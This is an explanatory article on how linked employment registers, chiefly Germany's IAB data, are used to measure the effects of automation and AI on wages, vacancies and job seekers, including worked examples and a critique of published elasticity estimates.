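# What linked employment registers reveal about the effects of AI and automation on wages and vacancies

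## What is a labour-demand shock, and why look for one in employment registers?

An employment register is an official record of jobs, built from the reports that employers must file for social insurance or tax. *The Rise of Linked Employer-Employee Panel Data* (Boza and Pető, 2025) counts 33 countries where researchers can follow workers and their employers together over several years, mostly in data drawn from such registers. Economists use these records to study what happens to hiring and pay when firms start to want more workers, fewer workers or different ones. The cause may be a boom in orders, a new robot or, more recently, a language model.

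In 1980, accounting clerks spent much of their day recording transactions, filing and doing basic arithmetic, all of which follow rules a programmer can write down. If a firm installs software that does these tasks, it may leave posts empty when clerks retire, so its vacancies fall. Any clerks it lays off register as job seekers, and with more applicants for each opening, other employers have less reason to raise pay. Most people expect this outcome, but the software also makes bookkeeping cheaper, so a firm that sells bookkeeping may win clients and hire. If the remaining work is the difficult part, the firm may instead advertise fewer posts, ask for better qualifications and pay more to people who have them.

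In the United States, the outcome looked most like the last of these. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) estimates that the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Computers also took over much of the routine work of stock and inventory clerks, but their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) attributes the difference to which tasks were automated. Accounting software removed the easy tasks and left the problem-solving, so fewer people qualified for the job. Scanners and inventory systems removed the tracking and pricing that had required training, and left counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do.

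### Telling demand from supply

A labour-demand shock is a change, not caused by workers' own choices, in how many workers firms want at a given wage. A labour-supply shock is a change in how many people are willing and able to do the work at a given wage. According to Autor and Thompson, the higher skill requirement for accounting clerks acted like a supply shock, even though software caused it, because it reduced the number of people able to do the job.

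The usual way to tell the two apart is by direction. Dvorkin and Marks (2026), in *Drivers of Wage and Employment Growth in Recent Years*, write the textbook model in two lines, with E for employment and w for the wage:

- demand: log E = α − β log w
- supply: log E = γ + δ log w

Here β and δ are elasticities. When the wage rises by 1 per cent, the number of workers firms want falls by β per cent and the number of people offering to work rises by δ per cent. A demand shock changes α and a supply shock changes γ. Solving the two equations shows that a change in α moves the wage by 1/(β+δ) times its size and employment by δ/(β+δ) times its size, both in the same direction as α. A change in γ moves employment in the same direction as γ, by β/(β+δ) times its size, and the wage in the opposite direction, by 1/(β+δ) times its size. With made-up values of β = 0.5 and δ = 1, a 3 per cent fall in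 demand lowers both pay and employment by 2 per cent. A 3 per cent fall in supply raises pay by 2 per cent and lowers employment by 1 per cent.

Data on vacancies and job seekers also help tell shocks apart. *Labor Supply Shocks and the Beveridge Curve* (Schiman, 2020), a study of Austria, separates shocks by how they move employment, unemployment and vacancies. Besides demand and supply shocks, it allows for reallocation shocks, in which some industries create jobs while others destroy them. The table adds the wage responses from Dvorkin and Marks's model, which has no reallocation shock.

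| What happens | Vacancies | Job seekers | Employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms want more workers | up | down | up | up |
| More people can and will do the work | either way | up | up | down |
| Jobs shift faster between industries | up | up | down | left open |

A larger labour supply can either raise or lower vacancies. With more applicants, firms fill openings sooner, which reduces the number of open posts, but lower wages and recruiting costs also encourage firms to post more. The second effect can be larger, as Austria shows. It opened its labour market in 2011 to workers from the countries that had joined the European Union in 2004, and Schiman estimates that the inflow of Eastern European workers temporarily raised unemployment by 25 per cent and vacancies by 40 per cent. The rise in vacancies was therefore at least partly due to labour supply rather than a boom in demand.

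Tightness, the number of vacancies divided by the number of job seekers in a labour market, has the same weakness. It rises when firms post more jobs and also when fewer people look for work. Börschlein, Bossler and Popp (2024) point out in *Scarce Workers, High Wages?* that wages rise in both cases.

When demand and supply shift at once, the direction of changes in pay and employment is also not enough to identify the shock. If demand rises while supply shrinks, pay rises, but employment can rise or fall depending on which shift is larger. Dvorkin and Marks therefore speak only of "net" shocks and warn that their method can misclassify some of them. It would classify the accounting clerks' higher pay and fewer jobs as a net fall in supply. But Autor and Thompson concede that software may have made clerks so productive that the market needed no more bookkeeping, in which case jobs fell because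 demand ran out. Pay and employment totals cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Why theory does not fix the sign

The leading theory of automation does not settle it either. In the task model, production is a long list of tasks, and firms give each one to a machine or to whichever group of workers does it most cheaply. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, give a recent statement of it. Automation acts on a group of workers through two channels. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks to machines. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labour that comes from lower costs: output grows, and with it the need for the tasks that people still do. In the simplest version, where worker groups do not compete for each other's tasks and the size of each group stays fixed, the percentage change in the group's real wage is

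(1/λ) × (growth in output − share of the group's tasks lost),

where λ measures how easily firms can substitute one task for another. So the wage falls if clerks lose 10 per cent of their tasks and output grows by 2 per cent. It would rise if output grew by 12 per cent, which would take an enormous saving.

Whether the affected group gains or loses therefore depends on how much money the machine saves. Acemoglu and colleagues use the term "so-so" automation for machines just good enough to undercut the worker. These machines take over tasks but add almost nothing to growth, so the group's real wage falls. A machine that does the work far more cheaply can leave the same group better off. The average wage across all workers rises in the model, but only because the model assumes competitive markets, constant returns to scale and as much capital as firms want at an unchanged price. Even then,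 the clerks can be worse off while the average rises.

The third channel is the reinstatement effect, the creation of new tasks for people. Advances in radiography made radiology a major occupation, and web design did not appear in American job statistics before 1990. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that this effect always raises the demand for labour. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18 per cent of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. But the new tasks may go to other people. Autor and Thompson note that few displaced factory workers became programmers. The economy can gain overall while the workers whose tasks disappeared lose a great deal.

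Measured task losses go with lower pay, at least when some kinds of groups are compared. Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and country of birth. Between 1980 and 2016, when a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours worked per person by 8.2 per cent. A 10 per cent gain from new tasks went with a relative wage gain of 8.5 per cent. Autor and Thompson compared 303 occupations over almost the same period and found that occupations shrank when they lost tasks, but their pay did not fall.

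The two results may well be compatible. When an occupation contracts, the losses of workers who leave for other jobs no longer count in the occupation's average, but they still count in the average for the workers' demographic group. Checking that explanation requires data on where those workers went.

### What an employment biography adds

An employment biography is one person's dated sequence of jobs, benefit spells and job searches, as recorded in the registers. In Germany, as Antoni and Schmucker describe, the research data centre of the Federal Employment Agency joins employers' notifications to the agency's own records using identifiers such as the social insurance number. According to KonsortSWD's *Meet the Data at Amtliche Statistik IAB FDZ*, a guide from a German research-data consortium, one of the centre's standard samples covers 2 per cent of these biographies, or 1,977,295 people.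 It dates each job to the day, starting in 1975 for western Germany and 1992 for the east. Each job also carries a code for the employer, so these are linked employer-employee data, in which each worker can be matched to their workplace.

An economist can use linked employment registers to follow the same clerk after a job loss. The registers show when the job ended, how long the search lasted and what the next employer paid. The harm from losing a job may last for years, and a survey of people currently in work would miss anyone who never returned to work.

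The economist can also separate a change in pay from a change in who is employed. If an office with five clerks on €14 an hour and five on €20 installs software and dismisses the five lower-paid clerks, the average wage rises from €17 to €20, almost 18 per cent, though nobody has had a raise. Some of the increase in American accounting clerks' pay could be of this kind, since Autor and Thompson compare the clerks of 1980 with largely different people in 2018.

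Finally, the employer code lets researchers compare workers within one firm. If the firm has a good year and raises everyone's pay, a clerk whose work the software has taken over and a receptionist both benefit. If a pay gap opens between them, it has some other cause, and the software is an obvious candidate.

### Four tools

None of this shows by itself that the software caused anything, because firms that buy it may already have been growing or in trouble. Economists have four standard tools for this problem, and nearly all research on registers uses some combination of them.

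Fixed effects are separate baselines for each worker, firm, market or year, which remove whatever stays constant about them. With a worker fixed effect, for example, the analyst compares a clerk's pay in 2015 with the same clerk's pay in 2012, not with a more talented colleague's pay. Börschlein and colleagues include fixed effects for workers, firms, labour markets and years together. Fixed effects do not remove the influence of things that change over time, such as a clerk's health or a firm's management.

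Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If pay rises by 2 per cent in offices that bought the software and by 5 per cent in offices that did not, the estimated effect is minus 3 percentage points. This estimate is right only if pay would have grown at the same rate in both kinds of office without the software. An event study helps test this assumption by producing a separate difference-in-differences estimate for each period before and after the purchase. If the pay gap was already widening three years before the purchase, the software is a poor explanation for it. If the gap was steady beforehand, the assumption is more plausible, but some other event in the year of the purchase could still explain the later change.

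An instrument is a variable that moves the supposed cause but affects the outcome only through it. Suppose we want to know whether a shortage of clerks in Nuremberg raises their pay. High pay may also discourage firms there from posting jobs, so cause and effect could run both ways. Börschlein and colleagues therefore use a leave-one-out instrument. They predict labour-market tightness for an occupation in one region from tightness for the same occupation in all the other regions, which Nuremberg's own pay should hardly influence. They acknowledge that this doesn't remove the effect of nationwide changes in productivity. If clerks become more productive all over Germany in the same year, demand for them rises elsewhere and their pay rises in Nuremberg.

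### Where the variation comes from

These tools work only if the shock hit some people or places harder than others. Studies differ in which people or places they compare, and that choice determines which effects they can detect.

Some studies compare regions. Llanos-Paredes and Frey looked at 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. A regional comparison can pick up workers whom firms never hired as well as those they dismissed, but the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that hit those regions at the same time. Other studies compare firms that automate with firms that do not. This comes closest to the decision to automate and suits the question of what happens to existing staff, but it misses jobs lost at competitors that lose customers to the automated firms.

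Research on generative AI often compares occupations, because researchers can score any occupation for exposure, meaning how far a technology could do or help with its tasks. But exposed occupations differ from the rest in other ways. A 2026 research review from Brookings, the American policy institute, lists pandemic over-hiring, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as rival explanations for the gaps these studies find.

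Exposure also measures only potential use, so job advertisements are a closer guide to what firms want. Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025), in *AI in Demand*, measure the share of advertisements that ask for AI skills in each German local labour market, defined as one occupation within one commuting zone, and link it to the employment histories of the people who work there. They look for displacement in the number of days a person is employed each year, for productivity gains in that person's earnings, and for reinstatement in the balance between new and disappearing skills in the advertisements. A firm that uses AI instead of hiring may post no advertisement, so this measure will tend to capture increases in labour demand better than decreases.

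The narrowest comparison is between workers who use a technology and colleagues who do not. It measures adoption, meaning actual use of the tool, and with linked records it can hold the employer and occupation constant. But if a chatbot lowers demand equally for everyone in an occupation, the comparison will show no difference between users and non-users, even though both are worse off.

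## What do the registers record about wages, vacancies and job seekers, and what do they miss?

The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of the Federal Employment Agency, maintains the Integrated Employment Biographies, a database that combines Germany's register data. Employers must notify the social insurance system about every employee at least once a year, and again when a job begins or ends. The Agency's own files cover benefits, job searches and training programmes.

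For each person this gives a list of dated lines. Schmidtlein, Schmucker and vom Berge (2025), in *Sample of Integrated Labour Market Biographies Regional File (SIAB-R) 1975-2023*, describe a recent version of the 2 per cent sample, with 76 million such lines. The lines for an invented accounting clerk might look like this:

| From | To | Reported by | Occupation | Workplace | Euros per day | Status |
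|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Jan 2018 | 31 Dec 2018 | employer | accounting clerk | A | 100 | full-time |
| 1 Jan 2019 | 31 Mar 2019 | employer | accounting clerk | A | 102 | full-time |
| 1 Apr 2019 | 15 Aug 2019 | Agency | – | – | 40 | unemployment benefit |
| 1 Apr 2019 | 15 Aug 2019 | Agency | accounting clerk (last job) | – | – | registered job seeker |
| 16 Aug 2019 | 31 Dec 2019 | employer | office clerk | B | 70 | part-time |

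The state collects these data to charge contributions and pay benefits, and the fields that affect those amounts are the most reliable. Pay determines contributions, so employers have good reason to report it correctly. Education does not affect contributions, and employers have left it blank in about 40 per cent of their notifications since about 2014. Most of the gaps below also arise because the data are collected for these administrative purposes.

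### What each field holds

The daily wage is the gross pay that the employer reports for a period, divided by the number of calendar days in it. A clerk on €3,000 a month earns about €100 a day. Since 2013 employers have reported many bonuses in separate notifications, and Börschlein and colleagues spread these payments evenly over the period of the job. A daily wage of zero means that the job continues without pay, for example during maternity leave or a long illness. An analyst who overlooks this will mistake leave for a collapse in pay.

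The occupation code has five digits and about 1,300 values. The first four digits describe the kind of work. The fifth gives the skill level: helpers need at most a year's training, professionals have completed vocational training, specialists have a bachelor's degree or a master craftsman's certificate, and experts have a master's degree or the equivalent. When a job fits several codes, the employer picks the one for the main activity. If software takes over half of a clerk's tasks and the employer leaves the code alone, the register shows no change. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) added surveys to the Danish registers partly to capture such changes in tasks, which usually go unrecorded.

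The workplace code identifies a site rather than a company. A company's branches share a number only if they are in the same municipality and industry, so when a company transfers a clerk from Nuremberg to Munich, the move looks like a change of employer.

Benefit records give the daily amount of unemployment benefit. For the means-tested basic benefit they give only the dates, because the amount depends on the household. Job-search records cover people who registered with the Agency, including some who still have a job. Both types of record have gaps. Data on the basic benefit are usable only from 2007, and some of the municipalities that administer it themselves have missed monthly deliveries since then. When a delivery is missing, an analyst may wrongly conclude that a person has stopped claiming.

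### Missing hours, capped pay and missing people

The hypothetical clerk's pay fell 31 per cent, from €102 to €70 a day. If her old job took 40 hours a week and her new one takes 25, she earns about 10 per cent more per hour than before. If the new job takes 32 hours, she earns about 14 per cent less per hour. The register cannot distinguish these cases because it records only whether a job is full-time or part-time, which depends on how the contracted hours compare with the usual hours at that workplace.

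Employers reported hours only from 2010 to 2014, when the accident insurers collected them through the same notifications. *A correction procedure for the working hours variable* (vom Berge, Umkehrer and Wanger, 2023) attaches these reports to the job records. About 16 per cent of the records have no hours. For the rest, employers could report hours actually worked, contractual hours or a standard full-time figure, and the data do not show which they chose. For example, a clerk with a 39-hour contract who is away for six weeks a year could be recorded as working 39 hours a week or about 34.5. Full-time contracts in Germany almost never fall below 35 hours, so the procedure starts by treating any full-time, full-year figure above 35 as contractual. It then estimates how each workplace tends to report and converts all the figures to contractual hours. The corrected distribution closely resembles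 the one in the official earnings survey, which is good evidence that the method works.

For other years, the standard practice is to keep only full-time workers, as Börschlein and colleagues do. This makes pay comparable, but it can distort studies of automation, because a firm with less work for its clerks may cut their hours before it cuts their jobs. Clerks who move to part-time work drop out of the sample, and for those who stay full-time, a cut from 40 hours to 37 looks like a pay cut.

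The registers don't record the highest earnings in full, because employers report pay only up to the ceiling for pension contributions, which changes every year and used to differ between eastern and western Germany. Researchers estimate the rest with a Tobit regression, a method designed for data in which some values are known only to exceed a limit. Börschlein and colleagues do this in two rounds. They first predict pay from personal characteristics, separately by year, gender and education. They then calculate the average pay of each worker's coworkers and run the prediction again with that average included, so that someone at a high-paying firm gets a higher estimate. *A guide to preparing the sample of integrated labour market biographies*, by Stüber, Dauth and Eppelsheimer, provides scripts for this step, and the newest sample includes a ready-made version.

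The ready-made wage comes with a warning, repeated by Schmidtlein and colleagues, that researchers should check how many wages in their analysis are capped and whether the imputation used every variable they want to study. For example, AI might lower the pay of some highly paid lawyers by 5 per cent. If the imputation has no information about which lawyers use AI, it will give those who use it and those who don't much the same estimated pay, and most of the real gap will be missing from the estimates. This matters for generative AI, which affects well-paid office work.

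The employment records do not include civil servants, judges, professional soldiers or the self-employed, because they do not pay into this system. A clerk who loses her job and becomes a freelance bookkeeper therefore disappears from the records, just like one who emigrates or retires early. The reason the employer or the Agency gave for closing her last record sometimes helps to tell these cases apart, but often it does not. Counting every missing day as a day without earnings exaggerates the harm to people who found work outside the system, while excluding everyone who disappears hides the harm to people who found no work.

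### The break in 2011 and the wait for recent data

In 2011 the social insurance system introduced a new occupation code, which employers had to use for notifications ending after 30 November that year. For a while, 20 to 30 per cent of notifications were missing the occupation, working-time status or education, and reporting improved markedly only in the first half of 2013. The new classification is much finer than the old one, so translating older codes into it produces substantial errors. Some apparent job changes across the break are therefore only changes of code.

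The switch also led employers to correct entries that had been wrong for years, so many workers seemed to move from full-time to part-time work while their pay hardly changed. Vom Berge and colleagues count a move to part-time work as real only if daily pay fell by at least 15 per cent, and a move to full-time work only if it rose by at least 10 per cent. Börschlein and colleagues avoid the problem by starting their analysis in 2012.

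Recent years are also incomplete because employers file some notifications late. The IAB uses files drawn up 6, 18 and 36 months after the end of each year. It treats the 36-month file as complete, and the 18-month file usually holds about 99 per cent of notifications. The sample that Schmidtlein and colleagues released in 2025 ends in 2023 and relies on a 6-month file for that year. The updated version of the fuller sample, *Sample of Integrated Labour Market Biographies (SIAB) 1975-2023 v2* (Schmucker and Vom Berge, 2025), also ends in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so these data cover little more than a year after its release, and 2023 is their least complete year. The missing notifications are concentrated in a few workplaces, which look in the data as if they have dismissed their staff.

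### Why vacancies are the weak link

The data on vacancies are much less complete than the data on jobs. A registered vacancy is an open job that the employer has reported to the public employment service. In Germany, employers must report every employee, but they may fill a vacancy through a newspaper, a job website or a friend without reporting it. Workers must register as unemployed to receive benefits, so the count of job seekers is fairly complete. It mainly misses people who look for work privately while they still have a job.

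Börschlein and colleagues estimate the missing vacancies using the IAB Job Vacancy Survey. In the last quarter of each year, about 15,000 firms report how many vacancies they have and how many of these they registered. Over 2012 to 2022, firms registered on average 45.1 per cent of vacancies for helpers, 44.3 per cent for professionals and 28.9 per cent for specialists and experts. To estimate the total number of vacancies in each market, Börschlein and colleagues divide the number of registered vacancies by the share registered for that skill level and year.

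Suppose the Agency has 100 registered vacancies for accounting clerks, a professional occupation, in and around Nuremberg. If the average share of vacancies is registered, the estimated total is 100 ÷ 0.443, or about 226. If 400 people in the area are looking for such work, tightness is 226 ÷ 400, or 0.56. Counting only registered vacancies, it would be 0.25.

For Germany as a whole, this measure of tightness rose from 0.17 in 2010 to 0.24 in 2012 and 0.56 in 2022. There were about six job seekers per vacancy in 2010 and fewer than two in 2022. The rise was uneven, and by 2022 vacancies outnumbered job seekers at every skill level except helpers.

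The result also depends on how local labour markets are defined. Börschlein and colleagues define 16,980 of them by combining 431 occupations with 52 commuting zones, which are groups of districts with many commuters within each group and few between groups. Using these zones instead of the original 401 districts reduces the share of commuters who cross a boundary to get to work from 39 to 10.8 per cent.

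Workers also cross between occupations, and a clerk may well apply for a secretarial post. As a check, the economists let vacancies in related occupations count in part, with weights based on how often people actually move:

weight = (share of clerks who become secretaries ÷ share who stay clerks) × (number of clerks ÷ number of secretaries)

If 4 per cent of clerks become secretaries within a year, 80 per cent stay clerks, and there are twice as many clerks as secretaries, secretarial vacancies have a weight of (4/80) × 2 = 0.1 in the clerks' market. So 200 secretarial vacancies count as 20 vacancies for clerks. Job seekers are weighted in the same way.

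### When a change in habits looks like a demand shock

The number of registered vacancies can change when firms recruit differently, even if demand for workers stays the same. According to the survey, firms registered 36.0 per cent of helper vacancies in 2012 and 53.4 per cent in 2016. If there had been 1,000 such vacancies in both years, the Agency's count would have risen from 360 to 534, a 48 per cent increase with no change in demand. Dividing each year's count by that year's share gives the correct total of 1,000 in both years.

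The correction works only at the national level, though. Taking logarithms shows what it leaves in:

log tightness = log(registered vacancies) − log(registered share) − log(job seekers)

The registered share varies only by skill level and year, so it cancels out when economists compare two professional occupations in the same year. The comparison then depends only on registered vacancies. If employers in one occupation or region change how often they register vacancies, the estimate changes even if the actual number of vacancies does not.

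If a commuting zone has 400 vacancies for warehouse helpers and 800 job seekers, true tightness is 0.5. Suppose employers there used to register 45 per cent of these vacancies and now register 60 per cent, perhaps because the Agency opened an office at the industrial estate. The registered count rises from 180 to 240. Dividing it by an unchanged national share of 45 per cent gives an estimate of 533 vacancies and a tightness of 0.67. True tightness has not changed, so pay has no reason to move, and an economist would conclude that tightness hardly affects wages. The leave-one-out instrument avoids this error when the change is purely local, because it uses only the other regions, but it would also rise if warehouses all over Germany began registering more of their vacancies at the same time. Registration can also fall. If software firms abandoned the Agency for private websites, the data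 would show falling demand for programmers even if demand had not changed.

The survey also introduces errors. The registered share of vacancies for specialists and experts fell from 33.6 per cent in 2012 to 25.7 per cent in 2013. If the number of registered vacancies had not changed, that drop alone would have raised the estimated total number of vacancies by 31 per cent. Some of the drop may be sampling noise.

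Still, the measure seems to capture how hard it is to recruit. Börschlein and colleagues cite Bossler and Popp's earlier finding that firms spend more on hiring, search longer and get fewer applicants where the measure is higher. Their own wage estimates also hardly change when they treat unregistered vacancies differently.

### From the vacancy to the person hired

Tightness describes a whole market, so researchers need to link each vacancy to the person who filled it to learn who got the job and how long the search took.

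Germany's Job Vacancy Survey asks each workplace about its most recent hire: the date, the requirements, how the firm found the person and how long it searched. The survey does not record the person's name or insurance number. *IAB Job Vacancy Survey data linked to administrative data of the IAB* (Lochner 2023) explains how a computer program finds the person in the registers. The program searches everyone who worked at that site during the previous 13 months for someone whose hiring date, gender, age and occupation match the survey answers. It accepts a match only if no other new employee fits equally well. If nobody matches exactly, it allows small differences, such as 31 days in the hiring date, two years in age or a missing occupation code.

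The program identified 57,582 hires from the survey years 2010 to 2020, and Lochner attaches each person's whole employment biography. About a quarter of the matches agree on all four characteristics, so a researcher who restricts the analysis to these exact matches has only 14,285 hires. In the largest group, 34 per cent of matches, one of the two linked records has no occupation code.

The method probably favours some kinds of job over others. A warehouse that hires ten men of similar age on the same day is unlikely to produce a unique match. Asking about the latest hire also favours jobs with high turnover. For example, an office that replaces its cleaner every few months and its accountant every ten years will nearly always report the cleaner.

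Austrian records link vacancies to hires more directly. In *Vacancy Durations and Entry Wages*, Mueller, Osterwalder and colleagues combine administrative records of vacancies, the workplaces that posted them and the workers who filled them. They can therefore measure how long a post stayed open without relying on a manager's memory, and relate this to the starting wage. A post may stay open for months because the employer pays badly, because the job is unusual, or because the person who took it was hard to find. Combining the three records lets them separate the influence of the workplace and the job from that of the worker.

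### How the countries compare

| | Germany | Austria | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | jobs dated to the day, employers report at least yearly | jobs dated to the day | monthly since 2008 | quarterly |
| Hours | full-time or part-time only, except 2010–2014 | no | yes | in a few states |
| Occupation | yes, about 1,300 codes | in the vacancy records, not the job records | yes | no |
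| Link to individual vacancies | through a survey, 57,582 hires | yes, in administrative records | not in the register | no |
| Publication lag | data to 2023 in a 2025 release | depends on the extract a research team obtains | data to December 2024 in a March 2026 study | data to mid-2025 in a study posted by May 2026 |

Denmark has the best record of pay. Its tax authorities collect earnings, hours, occupation and industry for every job each month, so researchers can tell a pay cut from a cut in hours. Humlum and Vestergaard added information the register lacks by surveying workers selected from it, and could match every answer to that person's earnings. Data on firms take longer to arrive. In their March 2026 study, company accounts such as annual revenue ended in 2022, so they could not examine whether firms that adopted chatbots sold more.

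The American data are the most recent of the four, but they have less detail. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which are published totals drawn from linked employer-employee records. For each industry and state, they show how many workers of a given age firms hired, employed and lost each quarter. Because the totals contain no occupations, the paper measures exposure to AI by industry and state, so an accounting clerk and a lorry driver in the same industry and state get the same score. The totals also cannot be used to follow a worker from one job to the next.

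Private payroll data fill some of these gaps. Companies such as ADP, which calculates wages for many American employers, hold monthly pay records, often with job titles, and researchers can use them soon after payday. But the records cover only the firms that chose to be clients, which may differ in size and industry from the rest, and the mix changes as clients come and go. If the clients employ 1,000 clerks and a firm with 100 of them switches to another provider, the data show a 10 per cent fall in clerical jobs. Researchers can restrict the data to firms that remain clients throughout, but they then lose new firms and those that close. And when a clerk leaves a client for an employer that uses another provider, the payroll records cannot show whether she found work, whereas a register records her new job.

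## How much do wages move when vacancies rise relative to job seekers?

Between 2012 and 2022, tightness in Germany rose from 0.24 to 0.56 vacancies per job seeker. Over the same years, the average real daily wage of full-time workers in private business rose from €106.25 to €114.62, or 7.9 per cent. Börschlein and colleagues find that the growing scarcity of workers raised pay only a little. When tightness in a local labour market rises by 10 per cent, pay there rises by between 0.04 and 0.11 per cent.

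### Why a plain regression misleads

In the German data, a simple plot of pay against tightness (vacancies relative to job seekers) has a clearly positive slope, but two things distort it in opposite directions.

Pay itself changes tightness, the number of vacancies per job seeker. If a union agreement raises clerks' pay in Nuremberg, more people look for clerical work there and firms advertise fewer posts. Posts that pay better also fill sooner, as Mueller, Osterwalder and colleagues found in the Austrian vacancy records, though the effect was small. All of this lowers tightness where pay is high, so economists who simply compare the two underestimate how much scarcity raises wages.

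Rising productivity distorts the slope in the opposite direction. If better software lets every clerk handle more accounts, each clerk earns the firm more money, so firms raise pay and advertise more posts. Pay and tightness then rise together even if a scarcity of workers has no effect on pay, and the economist overestimates how much scarcity raises pay.

### The German wage equation and its instrument

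Börschlein and colleagues draw a random 5 per cent of full-time workers from the registers and record each person's job on 30 June of every year from 2012 to 2022. This gives about 8.5 million observations, each assigned to one of the local labour markets formed from 431 occupations and 52 commuting zones. Their wage equation is

log wage = e × log tightness + worker effect + year effect + market effect + firm effect + personal characteristics + error

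The coefficient e is the elasticity of wages with respect to tightness. The four fixed effects remove permanent differences between people, markets and firms, as well as whatever moved pay across the whole country in a given year. The personal characteristics are age, education and whether the firm hired the person within the past year. So e measures only how much faster than usual a clerk's pay grows when tightness in her market grows faster than it does elsewhere.

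The plain version of this regression gives an elasticity of 0.007. It deals with differences between people and places, but not with the effect of pay on tightness. For that the economists use the leave-one-out instrument, which for occupation o, region c and year t is

Z(o,c,t) = [sum of log tightness(o,r,t) over every region r except c] ÷ (52 − 1)

In a hypothetical country with only three regions, tightness for accounting clerks doubles in Munich, a change of 0.69 in logs, and rises by half in Berlin, or 0.41. The instrument for Nuremberg rises by the average of these two changes, 0.55, regardless of how tightness changed in Nuremberg itself. The first stage of the estimation predicts each region's tightness from the instrument, and the second relates pay to the predicted tightness instead of the actual one.

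The instrument predicts local tightness well. A rise of 1 in the instrument goes with a rise of 0.88 in local log tightness, and the first-stage F-statistic is 2,740, compared with the traditional threshold of about 10. Using the instrument raises the estimated elasticity of wages to tightness from 0.007 to 0.011, the direction one would expect if pay feeds back on tightness and the plain regression understates the effect.

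### Why the answer is a range

The instrument does not remove nationwide changes in productivity, as Börschlein and colleagues acknowledge. They have no direct measure of an occupation's productivity, so they try four substitutes.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 0.0074 | 0.0005 |
| Instrument | 0.0113 | 0.0012 |
| Instrument, holding the firm's revenue per employee constant | 0.0101 | 0.0028 |
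| Plain regression, with a separate effect for each occupation in each year | 0.0060 | 0.0004 |
| Instrument, with a separate effect for each industry in each year | 0.0057 | 0.0011 |
| Instrument, holding the occupation's vacancies in all other regions constant | 0.0044 | 0.0017 |

All four checks lower the estimate, which suggests that nationwide productivity changes inflate the 0.011, so the economists treat it as an upper bound. They take 0.004, from the strictest check, as the lower bound. That check holds the number of vacancies elsewhere fixed, so the instrument can move only when the number of job seekers changes, for example when a large cohort of clerks retires. Such changes probably have little to do with productivity. The check is rather severe, though, because it also discards cases in which firms advertised more for reasons unrelated to productivity and then had to pay more.

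Both bounds are uncertain. The lower one has a standard error of 0.0017, so with sampling error alone the true value could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.008. The upper one holds only if productivity is the main nationwide disturbance. Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, and if firms everywhere responded by advertising fewer helper jobs, pay would have risen while tightness fell in every region. The instrument cannot remove that effect either, and the effect would push the estimate down. Still, the estimate of 0.011 would have to be very far off for the true value to matter much to the average worker. Eleven further checks, with broader and narrower markets, different treatment of unregistered vacancies and outliers removed, leave the instrumented estimate between 0.010 and 0.015.

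### Whose pay responds

The instrumented elasticity varies widely between groups of workers and regions. It is 0.016 for people hired within the past year and 0.011 for those already in the firm, which makes sense because pay is easiest to change in a new contract. It is 0.027 for specialists and 0.016 for experts, but only 0.008 for professionals, the group with ordinary vocational training. In eastern Germany it is 0.035, compared with 0.007 in the west.

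The elasticity varies most by pay. For workers in the lowest tenth of the wage distribution it is about 0.12, ten times the average. It falls quickly further up, and from the sixth tenth to the ninth it is too small to distinguish from zero. This is consistent with the result for specialists because the people who gain most are those paid badly for their skill level. Low-paying firms account for much of this pattern. Börschlein and colleagues argue that these firms had been holding wages below the competitive level and that tightness made this harder. They attribute about half of the decline in wage inequality over the decade to tightness.

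That last estimate probably overstates the gap at the bottom, though the ranking of the groups may well be right. The economists sort workers by the first wage they observe for each person. Someone whose first wage was unusually low will tend to earn more later, whatever happens to the labour market, and later years were also tighter. The minimum wage raised pay at the bottom over the same period. Their model allows each pay group its own response to tightness but uses the same year effects for everyone, so the coefficient can include faster wage growth among the low-paid that had other causes. The same applies to eastern Germany, where pay was lower to begin with.

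Firms also spread the gains across their workers. The elasticity falls from 0.011 to 0.002 when the comparison is limited to people in the same firm and year, but it is 0.009 when the firm's average pay is used instead of the individual's. So if managers become scarce, their secretaries get nearly the same raise. This is a problem for research on technology. Comparing a clerk with a receptionist in the same office is otherwise a good way to control for how well the firm is doing, but it would miss most of the effect of scarcity on pay.

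### How much of the wage growth does tightness explain?

Börschlein and colleagues conclude that rising tightness explains between 7 and 19 per cent of real wage growth from 2012 to 2022. They multiply the 133.3 per cent increase in tightness by each elasticity, which gives wage gains of 0.6 and 1.5 per cent, and divide these gains by the actual growth of 7.9 per cent.

The arithmetic does not fit the model. An elasticity from a regression in logs applies to the change in logs, and for a large change the two are far apart. The shortcut of reading a log change as a percentage works for a rise of 5 per cent and fails for one of 133 per cent. The log change in tightness is log(0.56 ÷ 0.24) = 0.85, not 1.33. The calculation then becomes:

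- lower bound: 0.85 × 0.0044 = 0.0037, a wage gain of 0.37 per cent, or 4.7 per cent of the growth
- upper bound: 0.85 × 0.0113 = 0.0096, a wage gain of 0.96 per cent, or 12.2 per cent of the growth

Scarcity therefore accounts for roughly 5 to 12 per cent of the rise in the daily wage, or between 40 cents and €1.02 of the €8.37 increase. The same correction applies to the claim that doubling tightness raises pay by 1.1 per cent. A doubling is a log change of 0.69, so pay rises by at most 0.8 per cent.

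Even the corrected share assumes that a relative effect between markets holds for the whole economy. The year effects remove changes common to all markets, so the elasticity describes how pay in tightening markets moved relative to pay in other markets. If tightness everywhere strengthened all workers' bargaining position at once, for instance through national wage agreements, the estimate leaves that out. The true total could be larger or smaller.

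### Scarcity is only one way technology reaches pay

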